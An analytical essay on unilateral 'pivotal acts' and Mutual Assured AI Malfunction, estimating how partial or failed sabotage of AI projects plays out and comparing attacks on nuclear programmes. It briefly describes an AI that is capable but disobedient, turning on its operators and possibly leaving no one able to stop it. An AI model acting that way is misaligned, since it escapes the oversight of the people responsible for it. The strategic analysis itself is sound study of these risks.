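# Partial and failed pivotal acts and AI sabotage: how to judge the escalation risk

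## Pivotal acts, sabotage as deterrence, and what a partial attempt is

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but some people who think somebody may soon do so have proposed strategies in which one actor forcibly stops others from building dangerous AI. Two of these strategies have drawn most of the discussion. A unilateral pivotal act is an action by one laboratory, group or state, usually taken with powerful AI and without the others' consent, that leaves the others unable to build unsafe AI. Sabotage as deterrence is a strategy in which governments threaten to disable a rival's AI project if the rival comes too close to dominance. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025.

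Both strategies look worse when we consider that they might fail or only partly succeed. A group might set out to disable every AI chip in the world and reach only a third of them, or a state might attack a rival's data centres and delay the rival by only four months. The attacker would then face much of the harm the plan brings on it and get only some of the benefit, or none. Judging such a plan requires knowing how likely these outcomes are, what happens after them, and whether the plan is still better than not acting.

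### Why Yudkowsky thinks somebody must act

The case for a pivotal act comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is extremely hard, but his argument for a pivotal act starts by supposing that one developer has solved it and has an aligned AI. He then considers what to do about everyone else.

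AI chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that an agreement among all the large actors to hold back would only delay the danger, because weaker and weaker actors, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power, would become able to build the same thing. Building only an AI that is safe because it is weak doesn't help either, since it can't stop another laboratory from finishing a dangerous system six months later.

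The first developer therefore has limited time to act. In a written dialogue with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in September 2021, Yudkowsky estimated this time at three months to two years in the best case, where only a few actors have the technology and many other social difficulties have already gone away. During that time, somebody has to "flip the gameboard" so that the world does not end when too many actors have the code.

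A pivotal act would need an AI because if people could perform one by ordinary means, they could do it today, and Yudkowsky knows of no act they could perform that way. The AI must be able to do things its makers could not work out. An AI that capable is dangerous if they have made a mistake in aligning it, so he does not expect anyone to find a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform.

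Yudkowsky's stock example is to melt or burn all the GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train most AI. In the 2021 version, self-replicating microscopic machines spread through the open air, find the GPUs and destroy them, and do nothing else. He does not recommend this, because the machines would have to handle an enormous number of details in the open world, and aligning an AI to build and direct them would be needlessly difficult. He has an easier act in mind but does not name it. He uses the GPU example instead because it shows roughly how much power the act would take (a mild overestimate, he says) and because it is just as far outside what mainstream politics will discuss. If someone objects, he can truthfully say that he does not plan to do it.

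Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a system that performs a pivotal task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He would accept so high a risk because he expects everyone to die otherwise. A reader who puts the risk from inaction at a few per cent can follow every step of his argument and still refuse such a system.

Yudkowsky's public efforts have since gone into an international ban. The Decoder, in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, quotes him telling the New York Times that an effective treaty shutting AI down is the only result he would call a success. He and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that such a treaty would need real monitoring and strict enforcement because some states might go ahead anyway. The argument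 about the first developer's window is still influential, though, and most people who discuss pivotal acts still mean something a laboratory might do.

### How the term narrowed

Yudkowsky wrote an article on the term "pivotal act" around 2015 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon recalls hearing people discuss the term only from 2020 onward, and much more after MIRI released its 2021 conversations, the series that opens with the Ngo dialogue. He thinks most people picked up the meaning from context and never read the article.

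"Pivotal" originally described any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, for good or ill, so an AI that killed everyone would have counted as a pivotal event. This was awkward because people asking how hard a pivotal act would be wanted to know about saving the world, which is presumably much harder than destroying it. In November 2021 Yudkowsky agreed to a revision that matched how others were already using the term. A pivotal act became a beneficial event that secures a win or drastically raises the chance of one, and "existential catastrophe" became the term for the harmful events.

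This definition depends only on results, so it does not require force, secrecy or a single actor. A world institution that actually prevented anyone from building a misaligned AI would qualify. The word "unilateral" adds that one party acts without the agreement of others. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts that humanity needs a change on that scale but objects to seeking all of it from a single agent.

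The Arbital article deliberately sets a high bar for pivotal acts and warns against stretching the term, because people who would rather work on something easier will be tempted to show that the easier work is relevant too. In its analogy, someone deals cards from a deck with a few aces, which represent superintelligences, red for those that turn out well and black for those that turn out badly. Raising the red share of the aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and slowing the dealer by one per cent would be even further from pivotal. By this standard, an attempted pivotal act that merely slows AI development has failed, however much it destroys.

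### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) examines what a government does when a rival seems about to pull decisively ahead. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. A state with sole control of a superintelligence might develop new weapons so fast that it could undermine nuclear deterrence and dominate everyone else. If it lost control of the superintelligence, it would endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten its rivals' survival, so they have a motive to sabotage the project first.

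Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces the argument to three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity (he notes that the roles could be reversed, or that Russia could stand in for China):

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone gets superintelligence. Delaney means by this that the Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power.
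2. Expecting that, China will sabotage American AI development.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Two conclusions can follow. One is a prediction that the United States will not reach superintelligence alone, because threats or attacks will stop it. The other is a recommendation that people try to get both countries to advance slowly together under the continued threat of sabotage, because this is the safest likely path. Someone can believe the prediction and still dislike the recommendation.

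Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold both. They call MAIM the default because the motives and the means already exist, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the reasons at more length in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology, and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt it. Advanced AI depends on large, conspicuous facilities and fragile supply chains, and security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer in a race wants to spend on the race. Hendrycks and Khoja also think rivals would have time to react, because most projections give months or years between the start of fully automated AI research (which they call an intelligence recursion) and superintelligence.

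On this view, the technology itself creates the temptation to sabotage, and the proposals are meant to bring some order to it. The main proposal is an escalation ladder, a list of hostile actions from mild to extreme. The lowest rung is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which might degrade a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), and then overt cyberattack. The higher rungs are kinetic strikes, which physically destroy facilities, and then broader hostilities that no longer concern AI alone. Delaney's own list extends to nuclear detonations, and he thinks each kind of action is much less likely than the milder one before it.

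A government with such a ladder has options short of war, and it can also use the rungs to communicate. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their redlines, the developments that would provoke sabotage, and back these discussions with transparency and verification. They do not think the redlines must be precise. Where other communication fails, they expect the rival to learn from an early, limited escalation that it has crossed one.

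The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power strikes first because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel a teaching device and note its limits. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a project it sees as an imminent threat before the project succeeds. They liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur can remain anonymous, since a developer may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. MAD has lasted for generations, but they ask MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably.

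They call this pre-emption. Strategists usually reserve that word for attacks on imminent threats, and call an attack preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability. How close a rival is to superintelligence will often be unclear, so much of what the ladder describes is better called preventive, the word used in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Critics have listed conditions that MAIM would have to meet to work at all.

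The two strategies conflict. To a rival government, a laboratory's preparations for a pivotal act would look very much like the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to stop, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing such dominance can count as an act of war. A group planning a pivotal act therefore has to consider that a rival may try to sabotage it.

### A threat and an attack are different things to judge

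If a government slows its AI project because it fears sabotage, the threat has worked without anyone losing a data centre or having a reason to retaliate. The Center for AI Safety holds that the threat of intervention might be enough by itself. If so, MAIM could fully succeed without any attack.

MAIM differs from MAD in what an attack can achieve after deterrence fails. Nuclear retaliation has little left to achieve at that point, because its only purpose was to deter, whereas sabotage under MAIM can still stop the rival's project. That sabotage may only partly succeed, and MAIM's advocates have to say what they expect to happen in that case.

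On the low rungs of the escalation ladder, the difference between threat and attack blurs, because a small covert disruption is an attack with its own consequences and also a warning of worse. The strength of the threat depends partly on what a partial attack would achieve, since a rival that expects sabotage to fail, or expects to repair the damage within weeks, has little reason to fear it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still achieve something if it failed to deter a rival from racing on. The rival would have to spend resources on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it ignored both negotiation and milder sabotage, it would reveal its intentions to everyone watching.

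### Plans that pay as they go, and plans that pay only at the end

The value of a partial attempt depends on the kind of plan. Some plans produce something useful with each step that succeeds. For example, if a programme develops several ways of inspecting data centres and half of them fail, the other half can still be used. Other plans are worth nothing until the last step succeeds, just as a bridge is useless until it reaches the far bank. With some plans, an unfinished attempt is worse than none, because it provokes people and leaves them able to respond.

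To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success, and the finished plan is worth 100 units.

- If each step is worth 10 by itself, the expected value is 90.
- If nothing counts until all ten succeed, the chance of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 35 per cent, and the expected value is about 35.
- If an unfinished attempt also does harm worth 40, because the rival retaliates or hides its work, the expected value is 0.35 × 100 − 0.65 × 40, or about 9.

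Once the harm reaches 54, the third figure turns negative, and it would have been better not to start. The steps are equally reliable in every case, so a planner who looks only at their reliability will miss this.

Unilateral pivotal acts are close to all-or-nothing, almost by definition. If an AI destroys half the world's GPUs and stops, the owners of the other half can still build what they had planned, and they now know what the AI's operators are willing to do. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice.

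MAIM is harder to classify. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that its benefits build up gradually, since each bit of delay and each clear signal is worth having. But the value of a delay depends on what the attacker's side intends to do with the time. It rises steadily if alignment researchers or diplomats gain a little from every extra month. If the world's safety depends instead on a project that needs six years, a six-year delay is worth a great deal and a two-year delay may be worth almost nothing.

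### Four kinds of partial attempt

Whether an attempt is partial depends on its aim, so its planners have to define full success beforehand, as the result that would make the attempt worthwhile. If they define it afterwards, they can present nearly any outcome as the one they wanted. Delaney, for example, sets a threshold in advance. For the purposes of his argument, he counts China as having sabotaged American AI only if the attacks delay it by at least six months. Attacks that delayed it by only five months would fall short, however dramatic they looked.

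A partial attempt is one that fails, stops halfway or only partly succeeds. There are four kinds, which differ in what the rival loses and what it learns.

In a *noticed and failed* attempt, the rival's project continues and the rival knows that somebody tried to stop it. It may retaliate, tighten its security or speed up, and the attacker has gained no delay to offset these responses. The rival may not know who was responsible, and much of what happens next depends on whether it finds out or guesses. A state that uses sabotage as a signal still sends one if the attempt fails and is noticed, but the rival may take it to mean that the state is hostile and not very capable.

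An *unnoticed and failed* attempt does the least immediate harm. It provokes nobody, and the attacker can try again. It also sends no signal, so it adds nothing to deterrence. If the attacker doesn't know the attempt failed, it will plan around a delay that does not exist. If the rival discovers the attempt later, the case becomes a noticed failure, and the concealment gives the rival a further grievance.

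An attempt *stopped halfway* leaves real damage and a victim who can still act, often without knowing whether more is coming. The attacker may lose its nerve or the means to continue, as when a government seizes the laboratory whose AI has begun destroying other people's chips. On an escalation ladder, though, the planner may want to stop early. If covert sabotage persuades a rival to negotiate, the saboteur has no reason to escalate further, and stopping counts as full success, provided that negotiation was the stated aim.

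The last kind is *completed but temporary in effect*, and it is the easiest to mistake for success. Every step works and every intended target is disabled, but the rival later rebuilds. If an AI melted all the world's GPUs and then shut itself down, people could manufacture more. Even if the factories were destroyed too, a generation of engineers could replace them, while better algorithms let old hardware do more. This is a failure for a pivotal act meant to keep unsafe AI from ever being built, unless the delay lasts long enough for another plan to achieve that goal. MAIM's advocates seek a delay of only some years, so the same outcome could be a full success for them.

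These kinds call for different judgements, but the same questions apply to each, in the same order. The first is what the plan needs to achieve and everything that has to go right for it to succeed. The second is what an incomplete attempt would achieve. For sabotage, this is mostly a matter of how much time the rival loses even if it hurries to recover, and past attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest evidence. The third is how those provoked by the attempt would react. A government might retaliate, and other developers and the public might stop trusting the attacker. Only after answering these questions can anyone compare the whole range of outcomes with the result of not acting, which carries its own risks. The last question is whether the planners can change the plan so that stopping partway does less harm. A changed plan has to go through the comparison again.

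## Listing what must go right for full success

Anyone judging one of these plans should first list every condition that full success requires. A condition belongs on the list if the plan could not fully succeed without it, even when everything else went well. Good publicity might help a pivotal act, but the act could work without it, so publicity does not belong on the list. Each extra condition lowers the chance of full success, and which condition fails largely determines what kind of partial attempt results.

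### Four conditions for a pivotal act

A unilateral pivotal act needs four things:

1. The AI is capable enough to carry out the act and obedient enough to do nothing else.
2. The act reaches every project that could build a dangerous AI.
3. The effect lasts until somebody has solved alignment.
4. Nobody interrupts the act before it is complete.

The two halves of the first condition are hard to meet together. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't perform a pivotal act, because the developers' opponents are roughly as capable as the developers and don't want to be stopped. He also thinks powerful abilities generalise, so an AI that can design microscopic machines to hunt down chips can design them for other purposes too. He compares running such an AI to running a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that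 keep it stable.

Developers usually train an AI to do a task reliably by letting it attempt the task a huge number of times and correcting it, but they can't run repeated failed attempts at a pivotal act. The AI's good behaviour would have to carry over from safe practice to a very different and dangerous task on the first try.

The claim that no weak pivotal act exists is unproven. It rests on this general argument and on people's failure to find one, and a single good example would refute it. The claim also concerns actors whose opponents are as strong as they are. A government with inspectors and courts is much stronger than the companies it regulates, so it might need far less from an AI, at least inside its own borders.

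Yudkowsky thinks almost all the difficulty lies in meeting this first condition. He thinks a developer who could get the risk of killing everyone below near-certainty could probably get it under 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. Someone who believes alignment is easier than he does should worry more about the other three conditions.

The number of projects the act must reach depends on how much compute a dangerous AI requires. If it requires an enormous data centre, there are few projects and they are hard to hide. As algorithms improve, smaller groups can build a dangerous AI, and the AI carrying out the act has to find all of them, including any that a hostile government has concealed.

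The third condition is that the delay the act produces lasts as long as alignment research still needs, and both lengths of time are unknown. Yudkowsky says the deadline disappears only if hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide, so an act that only destroys chips leaves a deadline in place. Planners can also speed up alignment research. In an example from the Arbital article on pivotal acts, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would do about 27 years of thinking per calendar day, so even a short delay might be enough.

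A pivotal act may buy little time even if it stops every rival. Suppose the AI shuts down every outside project for good and does nothing else. Its operators must still decide what a more powerful successor should aim at, and they may have to decide quickly because their own group is splitting or a government is about to seize the AI. If they hurry, they may choose a goal with a flaw that nobody notices until it is too late, even though the act itself went perfectly. Defining a pivotal act as one that buys ample time, as some people do, doesn't help planners, because they can't know in advance which acts will meet the definition. They need to ask what pressures would remain inside their own group once the outside competition had gone.

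The longer an act takes, the more likely it is to be interrupted. If a government, a rival or the operators' own staff have a 5 per cent chance of stopping it each week, a ten-week act has about a 60 per cent chance of finishing (0.95¹⁰).

### Five conditions for MAIM

Sabotage as deterrence needs the following:

1. The saboteur can see the rival's progress.
2. Both sides understand which developments would provoke sabotage.
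3. The saboteur has the means to disable the project.
4. It has the will to use them.
5. It acts at the right moment.

For an attack to work, these things have to be true. For a threat to work, the rival has to believe them, and the threat must also make the rival worse off than if it had held back. David Abecassis sets out the requirements for a threat in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives his own views and not the institute's. His checklist has seven items:

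- The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
- The deterring state can monitor the red line.
- It can communicate the line clearly.
- Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
- Its will is credible.
- The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
- The rival responds to costs and benefits.

He finds MAIM weak on the first six. He thinks the evidence on the last is mixed, since uncertainty about superintelligence could make leaders cautious or make them assume the worst and gamble.

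Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, measure MAIM against nuclear deterrence. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, visible attacks, clear attribution and retaliation that almost certainly succeeds. They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and that the other three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is unhelpful because MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even when its supposed requirements were strained. Their reply answers the objections about attribution and about retaliation surviving a first strike, but not those about visibility, red lines and whether attacks would succeed, which apply to any form of sabotage.

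### Can a rival's progress be seen?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that governments can reliably monitor a rival's AI progress. First, they would mostly watch chips, compute and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to observe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less than American developers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Second, progress may come too fast for an intelligence service to confirm it. Third, the work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Fourth, spying to monitor a rival is hard to tell apart from spying to steal its technology, so the rival will respond with secrecy and perhaps false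 information.

The saboteur may miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and concluding that China is racing to superintelligence. Because missing a real breakthrough could mean permanent domination, a frightened government will act on weaker evidence. Each side knows this about the other, which gives both a reason to strike first.

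Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of every 1,000 projects are dangerous, and an intelligence service raises the alarm for 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About two-thirds of its alarms will be false, even though the service is fairly accurate, because dangerous projects are rare.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That matters for comparing MAIM with doing nothing, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to see. They propose transparency as a remedy, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had argued that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to make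 the threat credible. To get them, it might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which he considers unprecedented.

This circular dependence is weaker if visibility comes in degrees. Ordinary espionage might support a rough threat, which might win a few inspections, which would support a more precise threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to mature in this way, but whether it can start depends on how much governments can see at the outset. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judged that visibility was probably high because the most advanced training required many thousands of chips. They warned that a rival would get little notice if dangerous abilities came instead from a little further training on an existing model. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also raises the problem, listing "threshold observability"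 among the limits of the nuclear analogy.

### A red line both sides understand

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is fully automated AI research. Abecassis sees two problems with it. It comes so late that it leaves little margin for error. Developers can also approach it gradually, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, because AI speeds up researchers by small amounts and no single step looks like a violation. Drawing the line earlier is difficult too. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do or how much later improvements will add. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, goes further and expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no obvious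 threshold at which to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend imprecise red lines with examples. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use words like "reasonable" also constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat triggered by something as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area) would not work. If fully automated research turned out to be too close to superintelligence, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider margins. Delaney adds that it is unclear exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO countries would never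 shoot one down.

These examples show that vague threats can deter deliberate acts, such as a state's attack on a power grid. But a company could cross an AI red line unintentionally while doing ordinary commercial work, and a vaguer line makes this more likely. Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these far more easily, but the world would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

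### Means, will and timing

Hendrycks and Khoja think the means already exist, because developers can't easily put their data centres underground and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Sceptics doubt that this would be enough to stop a project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nobody has tried such attacks on AI, and that a developer can rebuild facilities or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis notes that developers also watch their training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises he describes in the MIRI essay, the two sides often sabotaged and slowed each other, but he had not seen one in which sabotage halted AI development. He admits that this is a limited sample, and the players were guessing what sabotage could do. How long sabotage would actually delay a rival needs a separate estimate.

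The means of sabotage may also disappear with use. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim to defend against it. Policy could also remove the means deliberately. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr recommends dispersing and protecting it. MAIM requires roughly the opposite, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The third condition therefore holds only if both sides agree to stay vulnerable.

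Whether a government would use its means is a separate matter. Wildeford and Delaney note that training an AI is a normal activity today, while firing missiles at data centres is far outside accepted behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change when the stakes become clear, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect Chinese analysts to understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. But understanding the stakes, or even preparing a disruption, is a much smaller step than ordering one. (Whether outsiders would accept sabotage as self-defence is another dispute.)

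The threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons also affects whether a state is willing to attempt sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the threat to show that vague red lines deter. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American policy document behind it as a reason China might be afraid to sabotage an American project. Both could be right. If the threat protects the power grid, it may protect AI data centres too, and then the kind of deterrence MAIM relies on would also discourage the sabotage it requires.

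As for timing, Barnett and Scher say that states must detect and respond to dangerous development faster than a rival can "break out", meaning move secretly beyond the permitted level. In other words:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

If a government needs two months to confirm what it has seen, a month to decide and a month to act, the breakout time must be longer than four months. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years would usually leave enough time, but Abecassis thinks automated research could plausibly go too fast for anyone to respond. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it will be able to block the attack, so acting late could be as bad as not acting.

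Even if all five conditions hold, a threat may still fail because the rival has little to lose by defying it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues that a state loses its AI project whether it halts the project or somebody sabotages it, so it might as well keep going and hope. To change that, the saboteur would have to threaten harm beyond the AI project, which Abecassis considers much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, could still push a determined rival towards safer ones. That would be useful, but it is a smaller goal than stopping the rival.

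### Multiplying the conditions

If a plan needs five independent conditions to hold and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 59 per cent. For the whole plan to have an 80 per cent chance, each condition would need about 96 per cent. People who hear "80 per cent" five times tend to think the plan will probably work.

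Delaney makes a similar calculation for his three premises about MAIM. He gives the first, that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a probability of about 70 per cent. A small lead could grow rapidly once AI does the research, which supports the premise, but he doubts that even a superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens might survive for retaliation. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods lead to superintelligence.

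He gives about 60 per cent to the second premise, that China would then sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months. China probably wouldn't trust American promises about what happens after the United States becomes dominant, but it would fear escalation and might hope to catch up by stealing or copying the technology. He also gives about 60 per cent to the third premise, that the United States would back down. He thinks Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, although hawks might prevail, or development might continue in places that China couldn't reach. The product of the three probabilities is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

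The second premise includes several of the five conditions, since China couldn't cause a six-month delay without the means, the will and good timing. If those three were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84 per cent for the combined probability to be 60 per cent. Someone who accepts most of the doubts about sabotage should probably choose a lower probability than Delaney does.

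His total could also be too low, because it covers only the route in which China attacks and the United States then gives way. As he points out, an American government that expected this might decide not to race, or at least not visibly, and deterrence would then have worked without an attack. When a plan can succeed by more than one route, anyone judging it should add up the chances of each route without counting the same outcome twice.

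### How correlated conditions change the answer

If the conditions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their separate chances. Suppose the world has an even chance of being favourable to sabotage, perhaps depending on whether AI relies on a few huge data centres. If each of the five conditions has a 95 per cent chance of holding in the favourable world and 65 per cent in the other, each has an 80 per cent chance overall. The chance that all five hold is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.65⁵, or about 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they were fully independent and 80 per cent if they were perfectly correlated.

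When meeting one condition makes another harder to meet, the chance of full success is lower than if the two were independent. In an example from Barnett and Scher, security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology, but weak enough for rival governments to see what the projects are doing and interfere. If each of five conditions fails 20 per cent of the time and no two ever fail together, one of them always fails, and the plan never works. So five conditions that each hold 80 per cent of the time can give any chance of success from zero to 80 per cent, and multiplying them to get 33 per cent assumes they are independent.

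Some of the conditions for a successful pivotal act are positively correlated and others negatively. A more capable AI is more likely to reach every project, suppress them for longer and finish before anybody interrupts, so those conditions tend to be met together. But if Yudkowsky is right, greater capability also makes it harder to get the AI to obey, and disobedience is the worst of the possible failures.

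The way to handle correlation is to estimate the conditions in order, assuming each time that the earlier ones hold. The chance of A, B and C is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. Delaney phrases his premises this way, so he can multiply their probabilities without assuming independence, though he calls the premises largely independent. He does have to imagine properly the situation in which each premise applies. By the time the third applies, China has already set American AI back by six months or more. That would show that China was serious, which might make the United States readier to negotiate, but it might also make the American public furious.

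### What each missing condition leads to

If full success requires five independent conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance that exactly one fails is about 41 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent that none does. Exactly one failure is therefore the most likely result, so planners should know what situation each possible failure would leave them in.

| Plan | Missing condition | What happens | Kind of partial attempt |
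|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | The AI is not capable enough | The act breaks down and people notice | Noticed and failed |
| Pivotal act | It does not reach every project | The remaining projects continue, and their owners know what the attacker will do | Stopped halfway, in effect |
| Pivotal act | The effect does not last | Others rebuild before anyone solves alignment | Completed but temporary |
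| Pivotal act | Somebody interrupts it | Part of the damage is done, and the operators may lose the AI | Stopped halfway |
| MAIM | The saboteur cannot see the rival's progress | It attacks a harmless project while the dangerous one continues, or it never acts | Noticed and failed, or no attempt |
| MAIM | The two sides do not share a red line | The saboteur stops after a mild attack as a warning, and the rival misreads it and carries on | Stopped halfway |
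| MAIM | The means are too weak | The attack fails, or the rival soon repairs the damage | Failed, noticed or not, or completed but temporary |
| MAIM | The will is missing | The saboteur never acts, or gives up on a low rung of the ladder | No attempt, or stopped halfway |
| MAIM | The timing is wrong | Too early, and the rival recovers; too late, and it can block the attack | Completed but temporary, or noticed and failed |

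Threatening and then not acting does no physical damage, but the rival learns that it can ignore the next threat. The rival's project also keeps running, which may be the outcome the saboteur feared most.

The table leaves out a pivotal act by an AI that is capable but disobedient, because that outcome fits none of the four kinds. If an AI turned on its operators before the act began, they might be able to shut it down if it were weak enough. An AI strong enough to carry out the act might go on to do things nobody intended, and in the worst case no operators would be left to try again and no rivals would be left to retaliate. Planners should estimate the probability and harm of this outcome separately, because counting it as another failed attempt would make the plan look much safer than it is.

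## What past attacks on nuclear programmes achieved and provoked

There is no attack on a rival's AI project to study, so the nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. In those cases too, a government feared what a rival would be able to do in a few years, and the rival depended on expensive equipment at a small number of sites.

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Bombing an unfinished reactor removes the source of plutonium before it has made any. An attack on an enrichment plant stops production there but may leave behind the uranium it has already enriched.

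| Attack | What it destroyed | Effect on the programme | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | The reactor | Iraq had to take a slower technical route; historians dispute the net delay | Began a secret and better-funded weapons programme |
| Israel on Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 | The reactor | Syria never rebuilt it | Cleared the site and did not retaliate |
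| Stuxnet on Iran's Natanz plant, 2009–10 | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges | Expansion slowed for about a year | Replaced the machines and went on enriching |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants, wholly or in large part | The estimated time to a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 | Fired missiles back, then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

### Osirak

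In September 1980, a few days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iran tried to destroy the Osirak reactor near Baghdad but did only minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that without the attack Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost.

The raid achieved everything its planners intended, but whether it made Israel safer depends on what Iraq was doing beforehand. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was monitoring it. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (The Independent, 2021) reports that American documents declassified in 2021 strongly suggest the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions.

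The most detailed account of what followed the attack on Osirak is Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Her Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain know-how that would help if it later acquired an unmonitored reactor better suited to making plutonium. She described Iraq's effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by Jeffrey Fields in an article for USC Dornsife).

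According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in the nuclear programme's scientists and funding after Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, and by 1987 Iraq had begun work on the weapon itself. The article uses the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for military action that succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

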